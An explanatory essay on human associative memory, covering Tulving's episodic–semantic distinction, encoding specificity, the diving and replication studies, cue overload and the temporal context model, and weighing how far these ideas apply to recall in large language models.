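# Human associative memory, context and the prefrontal cortex as an analogy for recall in neural networks

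## What does it mean to say that a brain or a network recalls something?

Associative memory is searched by content, so part of a stored pattern, or something linked to it, brings back the rest. Human memory largely works this way. A word, a street or a half-finished task can bring back an event when it overlaps with what was present during the event. The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, take part in recall.

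Researchers and engineers often use this account of human recall to explain artificial neural networks, especially large language models. When a chatbot completes a line of Shakespeare or gives the right date for a battle, people readily say that the question "reminded" it of something in its training. How much that description explains depends on what "memory", "cue" and "context" mean, and those words have different histories in psychology and machine learning.

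### Terms from psychology

Psychologists divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval. Suppose a woman meets a new neighbour at a bus stop in the rain, and he gives his name as Martin. Encoding forms a memory trace of the meeting as she hears the name and notices a red umbrella. Storage keeps that trace over the following weeks. Retrieval is getting the name back when she sees him in a supermarket, and it can fail. A retrieval cue is anything present at that moment that helps her remember, as the umbrella probably would. Context, for a psychologist, means what surrounded the meeting, such as the bus stop, the rain, her mood and what she had been doing just before.

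Ordinary computer memory retrieves a stored item by its address, as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat by its ticket number. An associative memory instead takes a description, such as "long, green, torn lining", and finds the item that fits best. In *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond*, Manea, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue for computer hardware that searches in this second way. They point out that such a search can succeed even when the description is incomplete or partly wrong. They add that nobody has found an address-based memory in the brain, where context and association trigger retrieval. Their example is Proust's madeleine, the cake whose taste brings back the narrator's childhood. Researchers use the term pattern completion for the recovery of a whole stored pattern from a part or a noisy copy, as when a few bars of a song bring back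 the whole tune.

A person may recall an event or a piece of general knowledge. The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished the two in 1972, and Renoult and Rugg's *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* traces how his definitions changed. In his original wording, episodic memory concerns "temporally dated episodes or events" and how they relate in time and space. Semantic memory is a "mental thesaurus", organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules with no record of how the person learned it. Someone who remembers getting soaked under the Eiffel Tower on a school trip has an episodic memory. Their knowledge that Paris is the capital of France is semantic, and they probably can't say what day they learned it.

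Two of Tulving's later revisions bear on any comparison with machines. In 1972 he took episodic memory to be a more or less faithful record of experience. By 1983 he held that remembering is constructive, meaning that the cue and the stored trace jointly produce what the person experiences, so the memory need not match the original experience. He also came to treat the feeling of remembering, the sense that this happened to me, as central to what a theory of memory has to explain. He still distinguished episodic from semantic memory, but thought they interact almost all the time. For example, a person recalling a list of words from this morning also draws on general knowledge of those words.

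When a person fails to recall something, the information may be gone from memory, or it may still be there but out of reach. For example, someone who can't recall an actor's name may produce it at once on hearing the first letter. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, named and tested this distinction. Information is available if memory still holds it, and accessible if the person can retrieve it with the cues at hand.

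Their experiment used 929 high-school pupils in the Toronto area. The pupils heard lists of 12, 24 or 48 words in which a category name came before the word or words that belonged to it ("weapons: bomb, cannon"). Half the pupils then wrote down what they could recall on blank numbered lines, while the other half had the category names printed on the sheet. Everyone had learned under the same conditions, so any gap between the groups had to arise at recall. The gap was widest for 48 words from 48 categories, where pupils with the names recalled about 35 words and pupils without them about 16. When the pupils without the names were given them afterwards, they recalled more words on eight of the nine lists. Guessing cannot account for this, because in published word-association norms people responded to a category name with a given list word only about 6 or 7 times in 100.

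Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) concluded that we cannot infer what a person's memory holds from what they recall. They did not rule out that some traces fade or that new material erases them. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) go further and argue that there is no decisive evidence that stored information is ever permanently lost, and they take retrieval to be the main limit on human memory. Their reading is contestable, but it explains why the distinction between what is stored and what can be recalled appeals so much to people who study language models, which also fail at one phrasing of a question and succeed at another.

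### Where a language model's information comes from

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. The network's weights are numbers, typically billions of them, that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another. During training, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce prediction errors. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use.

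The prompt is all the text the network receives: the user's question, the conversation so far, any instructions or documents the software adds, and the tokens the network has already produced. The network uses the prompt and its weights to compute activations, temporary numbers that normally disappear once the work is over. The activations determine one new token, which the software appends to the prompt before the cycle starts again.

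Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for the general public, lists three places a model's answer can come from. The first is the model's weights, which it draws on when it names the capital of Peru with no help. Information of this kind is usually called parametric knowledge. The second is the prompt, as when a user pastes in a lease and asks how long the notice period is. The third is an external store, as when an employee asks about this year's holiday policy and software searches the company's documents and fetches the right page.

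The network can use an external store only through the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, the most common arrangement, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt with the question. The "memory" feature of many chatbots works similarly. The model writes a note of a user's preference, and the software later inserts that note at the start of a new conversation, with no change to the model's weights in between.

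Writers have compared each of these places to a part of human memory, but they disagree on which matches which. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) compares the weights to abstract long-term memory and the prompt to working memory, the small amount of information a person keeps in mind while using it, such as a phone number while dialling. Another survey, *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), treats the prompt as short-term memory and the external store as long-term memory. "Long-term memory" can therefore mean a model's weights in one text and a database in another. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) also uses Tulving's distinction. In its example, an assistant that handles customer returns keeps an episodic record of each request. After hundreds of requests, it might condense the pattern into a semantic rule, for instance that customers who report damage within seven days qualify for an express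 replacement.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the best-known version of the comparison in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that knowledge in the weights is "a hazy recollection of what you read a year ago", while anything in the prompt is directly in working memory. He attributes the haziness to compression, because training squeezes trillions of tokens into a few billion numbers. Patel had just given figures for the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. It stores about 0.07 bits for each token of its training text and about 320 kilobytes of activations for each token of its prompt, which is about 35 million times as much.

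Some writers reject these pairings. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) objects that people select, hold and rework what is in working memory, whereas a model's prompt is mostly a passive, read-only buffer. In *knowledge and memory*, Sloan argues that language models have no memory at all, because they have no experiences that build on one another. He compares the weights to inherited DNA, and the prompt to a pad of notes that someone finds in a hotel room and does not remember writing. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) have a narrower objection in *From Observation to Intervention*. They accept comparing brains and models by function, but state that language models lack lived episodic memory, which they define as memory of personally experienced events, with their sights, places, times and emotions.

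### Two meanings of "context"

In psychology, context is the set of circumstances around an experience. In machine learning, it is the input text, and a "context window" is the amount of text a model can process at once, up to a million tokens in Anthropic's current flagship models. "Recall improves when the right context is present" is true in both fields but means something different in each.

A man walks into the living room, forgets why he came, goes back to the kitchen and remembers that he wanted the scissors. The kitchen doesn't contain the answer, but it helps because he was standing there when he formed the intention. In Karpathy's example, a model gives roughly correct answers about a book from its weights, and much better ones when the user pastes in the whole chapter. Because the chapter contains the answer, a closer human parallel would be a student who opens the textbook during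 an exam, which few people would call remembering.

A prompt can also help without containing the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tests whether a model has stored a fact by giving the model the Wikipedia passage in which the fact appears, cut off just before the crucial name or date. The passage works more like the kitchen, because it surrounded the fact when the model was presumably trained on it. Engineers call both the pasted chapter and the truncated passage "context", but only the truncated passage resembles what psychologists mean by the word. Citing the success of pasted documents as evidence that models, like people, depend on context confuses the two meanings.

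Even the truncated passage provides less context than a person would have, since it consists only of neighbouring words, with no room, mood or earlier part of the day around them. A person also has to recall earlier experiences, while the text in a prompt stays available to the model. *When Context Changes* (2026), which uses theories of human forgetting to interpret how models confuse old and updated statements in a prompt, calls it a critical divergence that both statements remain fully visible to the model while it works.

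To keep the two meanings apart, "context" below refers to people's circumstances and "prompt" to a model's input.

### The analogy as an argument

The usual inference has two premises: people recall an event when the context at recall matches the context in which they stored it, and the brain and an artificial neural network are both networks of associations. The conclusion is that an artificial network brings back training material when its prompt resembles that material.

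The opening sentence draws on the encoding specificity principle, which Tulving and Donald Thomson proposed in 1973. It holds that retrieval succeeds to the extent that the cues overlap with what the person encoded. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) applies the principle directly to a language model, treating one set of the network's internal signals as cues, another as an index to stored traces, and a third as the retrieved content. The conclusion can be read in two ways, and many texts switch between them. It may be a prediction about behaviour, that a prompt closer to the training text will more often bring out what followed in that text. Or it may be a claim about mechanism, that the network finds the material by the same kind of process as a brain.

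In September 2023, a blogger informally tested what ChatGPT had kept from its training. Given the first six words of Hamlet's soliloquy, "To be or not to be", ChatGPT produced the whole speech. Given "Johnstown flood, 1889" in two separate sessions, it produced sound accounts of the disaster in different words. It produced nothing about a Dizzy Gillespie concert that the blogger had written about online. The blogger also tried fragments of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. ChatGPT identified the speech from seven of eight fragments that followed the natural breaks in its sentences, although it often placed them in the wrong part of the text. It identified the speech from none of four fragments that cut across those breaks, such as "fought here have thus". For three of those four, the blogger then added that the words came from a very well-known speech, and ChatGPT identified it each time.

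To explain this behavior in ChatGPT, the blogger turned to research on human associative memory, because recovering a whole from a part would count as associative recall in a person. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a witness in court who could not say how she came to be struck on the head without first recounting her whole day from daybreak. A musician who plays by ear and loses their place may likewise have to go back to the start of the tune. The blogger offered the human case as a starting point and did not claim that the inner workings were alike.

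Academic researchers borrow the same ideas, but more carefully. Calderon and colleagues use "encoding" for the presence of a fact in the weights and "recall" for access to it, "by analogy to human memory", and define both by observable behaviour alone. In one of their examples, a model can answer where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They conclude that recall is closely tied to the conditions under which the model learned a fact, which is very nearly the encoding specificity principle applied to a network. When a model recovers a fact only after working through intermediate steps, they compare it to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person needs extra effort to produce a word they know.

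*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies that state in language models. In one case, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-72B, a freely downloadable Chinese model, for the word that means the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, without input from others. It answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. Yet it picked the correct word, "unilateralism", from four options in every order they tried. When they told it that the word began with "u", it produced the word in 20 samples out of 20. A further 20 attempts without the letter, or with a wrong one, never produced it. Xia and colleagues describe the word as available but not accessible, citing Tulving and Pearlstone. They keep "tip of the tongue" for the human state and for what the models report about themselves.

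## How much does human recall depend on context?

The effect of context on recall varies greatly with the kind of context. Seeing a word that was studied alongside the target can double or triple recall. Returning to the room where people studied usually makes a small difference, and often none that experimenters can detect. A first letter or a category name can also bring back a word that seemed lost, but this doesn't show how much the original context matters.

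Tulving and Pearlstone gave half their pupils the category names during recall, which helped them remember words from more categories but not more words from each. On lists with two or four words per category, pupils recalled an average of 2.32 words from each category in which they remembered any, with or without the names. A pupil who forgot the weapons category lost both "bomb" and "cannon", and seeing the word "weapons" gave access to both.

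However, the pupils had heard those names during learning, and they already linked "weapons" with "bomb" before the experiment. Either fact could explain why the names worked.

### Studied cues and familiar associations

Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, designed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations. They chose a strongly associated cue and a weakly associated cue for each target word, such as "ice" and "blow" for COLD, or "white" and "train" for BLACK. When people respond to a cue with the first word that comes to mind, they give the target 42% of the time for strong cues and 1% for weak ones. If familiar associations make a cue effective, "ice" should help anyone who has just studied COLD. Thomson and Tulving predicted that it would help only people who had connected COLD with ice while studying it.

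The results of their first experiment, with 180 students and lists of 24 words, fell between the two predictions. Students who had studied the words beside weak cues recalled 10.7 words when tested without cues and 15.7 when given the weak cues again. When given strong cues they had never studied, they recalled 13.9, so cues like "ice" helped somewhat. Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak cues and studied words like COLD in the ordinary way.

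In their second experiment, Thomson and Tulving gave students a reason to pay attention to the weak cues by showing them again at the test. Students recalled about 18 of the 24 words on each of two lists tested this way. On a later list, the experimenters switched to strong cues without warning. Recall dropped to about 5.5 words, which did not differ reliably from the 7.1 words another group recalled without cues. Yet the same strong cues raised recall from 11 words to between 16 and 17 among students who had studied the words alone. Whether "ice" helped students recall COLD therefore depended on how they had studied the word. Because the sudden switch might have confused students, a third experiment mixed weak and strong cues within each list. Thomson and Tulving report that it also supported their prediction.

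Leo Postman got a different result in 1975. He gave cues for only half of the words at each stage, which left people less reason to learn every word as part of a pair. Strong cues then produced better recall than weak ones, whichever kind people had studied, although recall was still higher when a cue stayed the same than when it changed. What a person does during study therefore sometimes overrides a familiar association, but not always.

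### Words that people recall but do not recognise

In 1973, Tulving and Thomson turned these results into the encoding specificity principle, which holds that "what is stored determines what retrieval cues are effective". Oddly, the principle implies that a person may fail to recognise a word that they can recall.

*Encoding specificity revisited* (Hannon and Craik, 2001) describes an experiment that showed how recall depends on context. Participants studied pairs such as "whisky–WATER", knowing that they had to remember the word in capitals. They then saw a new word, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that it brought to mind, often including "water". Next, they circled any of their answers that they remembered from the study list. Finally, they saw "whisky" again and tried to recall its partner. They recognised 24% of the target words they had written down, but recalled 63% of the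 targets in the last step. A participant could fail to recognise "water" in their own handwriting, then recall it shortly afterwards when shown "whisky".

This was evidence against a popular theory that people recall a word by thinking up candidates and recognising the right one. On that theory, nobody could recall a word they fail to recognise. Tulving and Thomson proposed that participants had stored water as something to drink, while "lake" made them think of water to swim in. Psychologists later found the same pattern in general knowledge. People may fail to recognise "Cooper" as a famous surname, yet recall it when asked who wrote *The Last of the Mohicans*.

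Individual words differed widely from the average of 24%. Participants recognised some targets, such as QUEEN and STUPID, more than half the time. They never recognised COLD, LIGHT or WATER, though at least 13 people had written down each of them. Hannon and Craik suspected that the sense of the word explained the difference. "Brave–WEAK" and "strong–WEAK" call up much the same meaning of "weak", whereas "ground–COLD" and "hot–COLD" call up different meanings of "cold".

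Hannon and Craik tested the idea by varying how each cue related to its target. A cue could be similar in meaning to the target, as "female" is to WOMAN, or contrast with it, as "man" does. When both the study cue and the later cue were similar to the target, participants recognised 46% of the targets they had written down. When both cues contrasted with it, they recognised 53%. Changing from a contrasting study cue to a similar later one lowered recognition to 32%, as Hannon and Craik expected. The opposite change should have lowered it too, but recognition stayed at 46%.

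In the last step, every participant got back the exact cue they had studied, so study and test matched as closely as the experimenters could make them. Recall still differed reliably depending on whether the original pair had been similar, contrasting or unrelated. Getting the original cue back matters a great deal, but how well the person connected it with the target also matters.

### Divers on land and underwater

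In all these experiments the cue was a word on a page or screen that people had a reason to notice. The more familiar claim about context is that people remember something better in the place where they learned it, even if they paid no attention to the place. Textbooks usually support this claim with an experiment that Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley published in 1975.

Sixteen divers near Oban, in Scotland, listened to lists of 36 unrelated words, either on land or about seven metres underwater. Four minutes later they wrote down what they could remember, in the same setting or the other one. Each diver went through all four combinations over four days. Vaia's *Cue Dependent Forgetting*, a study guide, gives the average number of words they recalled:

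| | Recall on land | Recall underwater |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on land | 13.5 | 8.6 |
| Learning underwater | 8.4 | 11.4 |

Averaged over the two settings, the divers recalled about 12.5 words when they learned and were tested in the same place, and 8.5 when the place changed. A second experiment tested whether the disruption of getting into or out of the water caused some of that gap. Divers who learned on land, went into the water and returned before the test did about as well as divers who stayed on land throughout.

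Murre (2021) published the first replication 46 years after the original experiment, in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, using 16 experienced divers in Amsterdam. The crucial test was whether the best place to recall a list depended on where the diver had learned it, and this interaction was not significant (F = 1.999, p = 0.163). The divers recalled words learned on land equally well on land and underwater. They recalled words learned underwater better on land, which is the reverse of the original finding.

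The replication differed from the original in several ways. Murre's divers used a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep, so the two settings differed less than a Scottish beach and the cold sea. They completed all four conditions in about an hour and a half, and words from earlier lists may have interfered with later ones. Every diver also changed setting during the four-minute wait, so those tested where they had learned moved twice and the others once. A television crew filmed the day, but Murre points out that the original divers had distractions too, including a near miss with an amphibious army vehicle.

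A correction two months after publication changed the statistics but not the conclusion. The psychologist Sean Mackinnon reanalysed the data and showed that the analysis should have compared each diver's own scores across the four conditions. Murre (2022) accepted the correction in an addendum, and it made the interaction significant (p = 0.017). A significant interaction means only that the effect of the recall setting differed between the two learning settings. This can happen even when staying in the same place does not help recall, as was the case in these data.

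How much this failure counts against the original depends on the size of the effect. Psychologists often express an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and normally call 0.8 large. Murre calculated that Godden and Baddeley's result implied a d of at least 2.7, so large that a replication with 16 divers should almost certainly have found it. The replication is therefore good evidence against an effect of that size, at least in a swimming pool, but 16 divers are too few to reliably detect a much smaller one.

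### How large is the usual effect?

Steven Smith and Edward Vela's 2001 meta-analysis of studies on surroundings and memory found that the effect was reliable overall. Citing their work, Murre puts the effect size at around 0.25 in many circumstances. If scores on a word list have a standard deviation of four words, that means people recall one extra word on average when tested in the original setting. The average person tested there would do better than about 60% of people tested in a different one. Murre's figure of 2.7 comes from comparing divers with themselves, which tends to give higher values, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the most famous demonstration of the effect is still far from typical.

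In *Context-dependent memory effects in two immersive virtual reality environments*, Shin, Masís-Obando and colleagues (2021) used virtual reality to place people underwater or on Mars, and gave each world its own body of background knowledge. People recalled items better in the world where they had studied them. The benefit was larger for items they had judged relevant to that world while studying, which suggests that a setting helps most when people use it to make sense of what they are learning. People have little reason to do this when they hear a list of unrelated words on a beach.

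By contrast, Bibik, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Virtual Reality In a Replication of Godden and Baddeley*, used virtual reality goggles to simulate the original land and sea settings and did not reproduce the result. Their conference abstract reports no numerical results, so it is only weak evidence against the original finding with divers. FORRT's *Context‐Dependent Memory in Two Natural Environments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only Murre's attempt and records it as a failure.

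Weaker changes of scene affect recall even less. *Reinstating verbal memories with virtual contexts* (2019) pooled two experiments, with 80 people in all, that used background images on a computer screen. The average score was 5.7 when the original image was shown again and 6.0 when it was not. The data were about 16 times more probable if repeating the image made no difference than if it helped.

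An argument about language models that starts with the evidence from divers therefore relies on the weakest part of the human evidence. The word-pair experiments are better evidence for it, and they concern specific cues that people used while learning.

### When the test supplies a better cue

Surroundings matter least when a person has a better cue. In 1980 Godden and Baddeley repeated the diving procedure with a recognition test, in which divers saw words and judged whether each had been on the list. Simply Psychology's *Context Dependent Memory* reports that changing the setting made no difference. Being in the sea adds very little when the test already shows the diver the word "table", but a diver writing on a blank page has few other reminders.

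Context affects memory less when a stronger cue is available, which psychologists call outshining. The thesis *Effects of context encoding and cuing* tested this by having people learn material against a background of film scenes. Bringing back the scene at the test had little effect on memory when people also had a verbal cue, but a significant effect without the cue. Murre notes, however, that several more recent studies have found effects of surroundings on recognition under some conditions.

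People who concentrate on the meaning of the material while learning it, or on their own thoughts, may take in so little of the room that it can't remind them of anything later. Smith and Vela found smaller context effects in studies of such learning, and also when people in a new room deliberately imagined the old one. A null result is harder to interpret if people can still bring the old room to mind after leaving it.

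People can also use other cues when their surroundings don't help them remember. Vaknin, Raz-Groman and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual reinstatement affects semantic organization*, had 141 people study lists of words online while classical, jazz or meditation music played. Each list contained pairs with related meanings, such as "pilot" and "airplane", placed apart from each other. People recalled slightly more words when the same music played at the test, but the difference was not significant. When the music was different, they more often followed a word with one of related meaning. Vaknin and colleagues conclude that people rely more on meaning when the surroundings offer little help. Context can therefore change the order in which people recall words without much changing how many they recall. The music did not alter the tendency to recall words together if they had been close together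 in the list, which many researchers attribute to temporal context, a slowly changing mental state made of recent experience.

### Matching a memory or singling it out

Nairne (2002), in *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match*, argues that a cue is effective because it points to the target and to little else. All the findings so far also fit the idea that a cue works by resembling what the person stored. Nairne accepts that recall usually improves as the cue and the stored memory become more alike, but he argues that this link is a correlation and not the cause. He compares it to how bright a light looks, which depends on how much the light stands out from its surroundings. A lamp that glows in a dark room is hard to see in sunshine.

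Suppose someone studies 99 words and one picture, of a penguin. If asked to recall the picture, they will almost certainly say "penguin". If "penguin" had instead been the hundredth word, asking them to recall a word would be nearly useless as a cue for it, because the cue would fit the other 99 words equally well. Psychologists call this cue overload.

A simple rule makes the argument precise. Let the chance of recalling a target be the cue's match to the target, divided by the sum of its matches to every memory in competition, including the target:

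recall = target match ÷ (target match + competing matches)

A cue that matches a memory better can still make recall less likely if it also matches a competing memory better. Suppose the woman who met Martin at a bus stop in the rain sees a red umbrella, which matches her memory of him at 0.6 and her memory of another neighbour, Peter, at 0.2. Her chance of recalling Martin is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If she returns to the bus stop in the rain, the scene matches her memory of Martin at 0.8. But she also met Peter there in the rain, so the scene matches her memory of him at 0.8 too, and her chance of recalling Martin falls to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5.

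In *Memory as Discrimination*, Poirier, Nairne and colleagues (2012) ran four experiments on how the match between cues and a target affects recall. In three of them, participants learned how trios of cues went with four targets, so the researchers could add a cue that matched the target but was also linked to other targets. A closer match could improve recall, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Recall got worse when the added cue made the whole set of cues a poorer guide to the target. They concluded that the degree of match did not determine whether recall succeeded.

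If Nairne's account of human memory also applies to language models, a prompt closer to the training text should help recall only if it doesn't fit many other texts equally well.

Defenders of encoding specificity can reply that the principle does not imply that every increase in match improves recall. Hannon and Craik quote Tulving's 1983 version, in which a person recollects an event "if and only if" the stored trace and the information at retrieval are sufficiently similar. Nairne's objection does not refute the "only if" part. Under the rule above, a cue must overlap with the target to single it out, because a cue with no match gives zero recall, however few competitors there are.

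The "if" part is harder to defend. At the bus stop the match is high, but the woman has only an even chance of thinking of Peter. A defender could say that "sufficiently similar" means more similar to the target than to its rivals, but that accepts most of Nairne's argument.

Nairne's rule is also incomplete, because it ignores how strong the matches are overall. If the umbrella matched Martin at only 0.06 and Peter at 0.02, the rule would still give Martin 0.75, though such a weak reminder would probably bring back neither man. An older theory, the search of associative memory model, handles this by dividing recall into two steps. As Vaknin and colleagues explain it, a memory's strength relative to its competitors determines how likely it is to come up in the search, and its absolute strength then determines whether enough of it returns for the person to say the word. On this model, the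 woman needs a cue that favours Martin over Peter and fits Martin well enough to bring back his name.

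## Why does remembering one thing bring back what happened next to it?

One memory can cue another. Someone describing a holiday mentions the ferry that broke down, then the café where they waited for the next one. Psychologists mostly study this with free recall, in which people see a list of words one at a time and then say as many as they can remember, in any order. They get no cues, so any pattern in the order of their answers comes from how they search their memory.

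People often start with one of the last words on the list. After that, they tend to move to a word that was close on the list to the one they just said. Psychologists call this tendency the contiguity effect and measure it by lag, the distance between two words in the studied list. Suppose the list is "lamp, river, coat, pencil, monkey, bread", and someone recalls "pencil", then "monkey", then "coat". The move from the fourth word to the fifth has a lag of +1, and the move from the fifth back to the third, −2. For each lag, researchers count how often people made that move and divide by how often they could have made it. This person had already said "pencil", so a move of −1 after "monkey" doesn't count as one they could have made.

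Howard and Kahana (2001), in *A Distributed Representation of Temporal Context*, show the resulting probabilities for six data sets that other researchers published between 1962 and 1978. All six curves peak at the nearest neighbours, fall with distance, and are higher for forward moves than for backward ones.

The pattern also appears outside word lists. Lohnas and Healey (2021), in *The role of context in episodic memory*, describe an experiment in which people took an audio tour of the artworks on one floor of a hospital and later reported everything they could remember. Their accounts followed the order of the tour about as closely as recall follows the order of a word list, with the same forward bias.

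### A mental state that drifts and returns

Theories going back to the 1950s held that a person's mental state drifts at random and that each word on a studied list becomes linked to the person's state when they see it. This explains why people recall the end of the list first, since their state at the test still resembles the state in which they saw the last few words. But it doesn't explain why someone who has just recalled a word from the middle goes on to its neighbours. That would require the mental state to "jump back in time", as Howard and Kahana put it.

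Their temporal context model provides a way for this to happen. In the model, the words themselves cause the drift. Reading "pencil" brings back a little of the situations in which the person has met pencils before, such as school desks, and this mixes with whatever was already in mind. Recalling "pencil" later brings back those older associations and also the mental state in which the person studied the word. One equation describes the drift:

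t(i) = ρ · t(i−1) + β · t_in(i)

Here t(i) is the temporal context after word i, a long list of numbers (a vector), and t_in(i) is what word i brings to mind. β sets how much of t_in(i) enters the context, and ρ sets how much of the previous context remains. For unrelated words, ρ = √(1 − β²), which keeps the vector the same length at every step. Context changes only when something new comes in, so the model predicts that an empty pause will not make people forget the last words. Howard and Kahana cite experiments consistent with this prediction.

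Two matrices, or grids of connection strengths, link words and contexts. The item-to-context matrix takes a word and returns the contexts that go with it. The context-to-item matrix takes a context and supports each word according to how closely that context resembles the one in which the person studied the word. When a word appears during study, it retrieves its older associations, which blend into the current context. Both matrices then store a link between the word and this blended context. During recall, the current context cues a word, the word retrieves its own context, and the updated context cues the next word.

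### A worked example

If β is 0.6 and the words are unrelated, ρ is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. The context after "monkey" keeps 0.8 of the context after "pencil", so the similarity between the two contexts is 0.8. The similarity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for words two places apart and 0.51 for words three places apart. These figures are the same forward and backward through the list. If recalling "pencil" restored only the context in which it was studied, "coat" and "monkey" would get equal support, and people would show contiguity without a forward bias.

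The bias comes from the older associations. The school desks entered the person's context with "pencil" and lingered while they read "monkey" and "bread", but they were absent when the person read "coat". They therefore support the next word by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the following two by 0.38 and 0.31, and they give no support to any earlier word. If both parts of the restored context count equally, the support for each neighbour is as follows:

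| Place relative to the recalled word | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context at study | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Older associations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Total | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

The next word gets 1.6 times as much support as the previous one. These totals are not probabilities, because the words compete, much as in Nairne's rule. The full cue also includes some context from just before the recall, which the table leaves out.

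In this example, the word three places ahead gets slightly more support than the word just behind, but in real data people usually move to the word just behind more often. The model has a setting that corrects this by giving the older associations a little less weight.

The model also explains why people largely lose their advantage in recalling the end of a list if they do arithmetic for a while after the last word, but regain much of it if they do the same arithmetic between all the other words too. Assume that each period of arithmetic shifts context as much as seven words would. With arithmetic only at the end, the context at the test has a similarity of 0.21 to the last word's context and 0.17 to the previous word's, so neither word stands out. With arithmetic between the words as well, the similarity for the last word stays at 0.21 but the similarity for the previous word drops to 0.04,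 so the last word stands out clearly.

Howard and Kahana fitted the model to their own 1999 experiments, in which people studied lists of 12 nouns and judged how concrete each one was, which left them little chance to rehearse. With the same settings throughout, the model reproduced the better recall of the last words, the contiguity effect and the forward bias, whether or not people did arithmetic between the words. Howard and Kahana call the fits acceptable but not "numerically spectacular". Their model does not explain why people also remember the first word well, and it leaves out words from earlier lists, which people sometimes recall by mistake.

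### Adding meaning and tasks

When recalling a list, people also group words by meaning, even words that were far apart on the list. *A Context Maintenance and Retrieval Model of Organizational Processes in Free Recall* (Polyn, Norman and Kahana, 2009) extended the temporal context model to cover this. In the context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), the context-to-item matrix holds longstanding links from before the experiment, so a context containing "pencil" gives "paper" some support wherever it was on the list.

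CMR also adds a second kind of context, source context, which includes the task a person was doing with each word. Tests of the model used lists in which people switched between two tasks. Lohnas, Healey and Davachi explain in *Neural Temporal Context Reinstatement of Event Structure During Memory Recall* that the model matched people's recall better when a switch of task also caused an extra shift in temporal context. Adjacent words on either side of a switch then have less similar contexts than adjacent words within the same task, as if more time had passed between them.

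### Are the words simply linked to each other?

The main rival theory, chaining, is simpler because it doesn't require a drifting context. In this theory, "pencil" brings back "monkey" because the two words were in mind together and became directly linked. The forward bias follows if forward links are stronger than backward ones. In the usual version, links form between words that are in a short-term store at the same time, and the store holds only a few items.

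Long delays between words test this version best, because they should prevent the links from forming. In the 1999 experiments, 16 seconds of demanding arithmetic between words did not measurably change the shape of the contiguity curve. The same arithmetic after the last word greatly reduced the advantage for words at the end of the list, so it is hard to argue that people were still holding the previous word in mind when the next one appeared.

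Contiguity also appears over much longer periods. In *The Persistence of Memory* (Howard, Youker and Venkatadass, 2008), people studied and recalled 48 lists, then took a surprise test on all the words. When they moved from one list to another, they favoured nearby lists, even across several hundred seconds. Lohnas and Healey describe a study in which people received one word an hour on their phones and still showed contiguity with a forward bias. In another study, people recalling news stories from the two-year campaign before the 2016 American presidential election tended to follow one story with another that had broken within ten days of it.

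A defender of chaining can answer that people deliberately connect the words, for example by making up a story about a monkey with a pencil. Such strategies seem to account for part of the usual contiguity effect, and perhaps for much of its forward bias, but not for the whole effect. To test their role, Karl Healey asked people in 2018 to make simple judgements about words, such as whether each object would fit in a shoebox, and then unexpectedly asked them to recall the words. The contiguity effect was smaller and the forward bias weaker, but contiguity did not disappear. It also survived in a later experiment that combined a surprise test with distracting tasks between the words.

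Lohnas and Kahana found in 2014 that people were more likely to move one place forward if they had just done so than if they had just jumped more than three places. If the last word recalled were the only cue, the previous move should not matter, so this counts against chaining from the last word alone. The result fits the temporal context model, in which traces of earlier recalls remain in the cue, but it fits equally well with a chaining model in which several recent words act as a joint cue.

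The two theories are closer than they first appear. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares attention heads in language models with a version of CMR that links each word to the context left by the words before it. When β is 1, each new word completely replaces the old context, so "monkey" can be linked only to "pencil", the word before it. The model then recalls the list in perfect order, as a chain would. When β is 0.7, it skips words and sometimes goes backwards, as people do. On this view, the theories disagree about how much of the cue is older than the last word.

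The long delays cause problems for the temporal context model too. With ρ at 0.8, two words 20 places apart have a similarity of only about 0.01, so one rate of drift can hardly account for both neighbouring words and news stories from the same week. Recall of news stories and of events from people's own lives also lacks a consistent forward bias. Howard and others have since proposed versions in which context changes at many rates at once. *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* (Cao, Bladon and colleagues, 2022) provides some support for this. It reports that hippocampal cells in rats fire at different delays after an event, with more cells covering the first moments than later ones.

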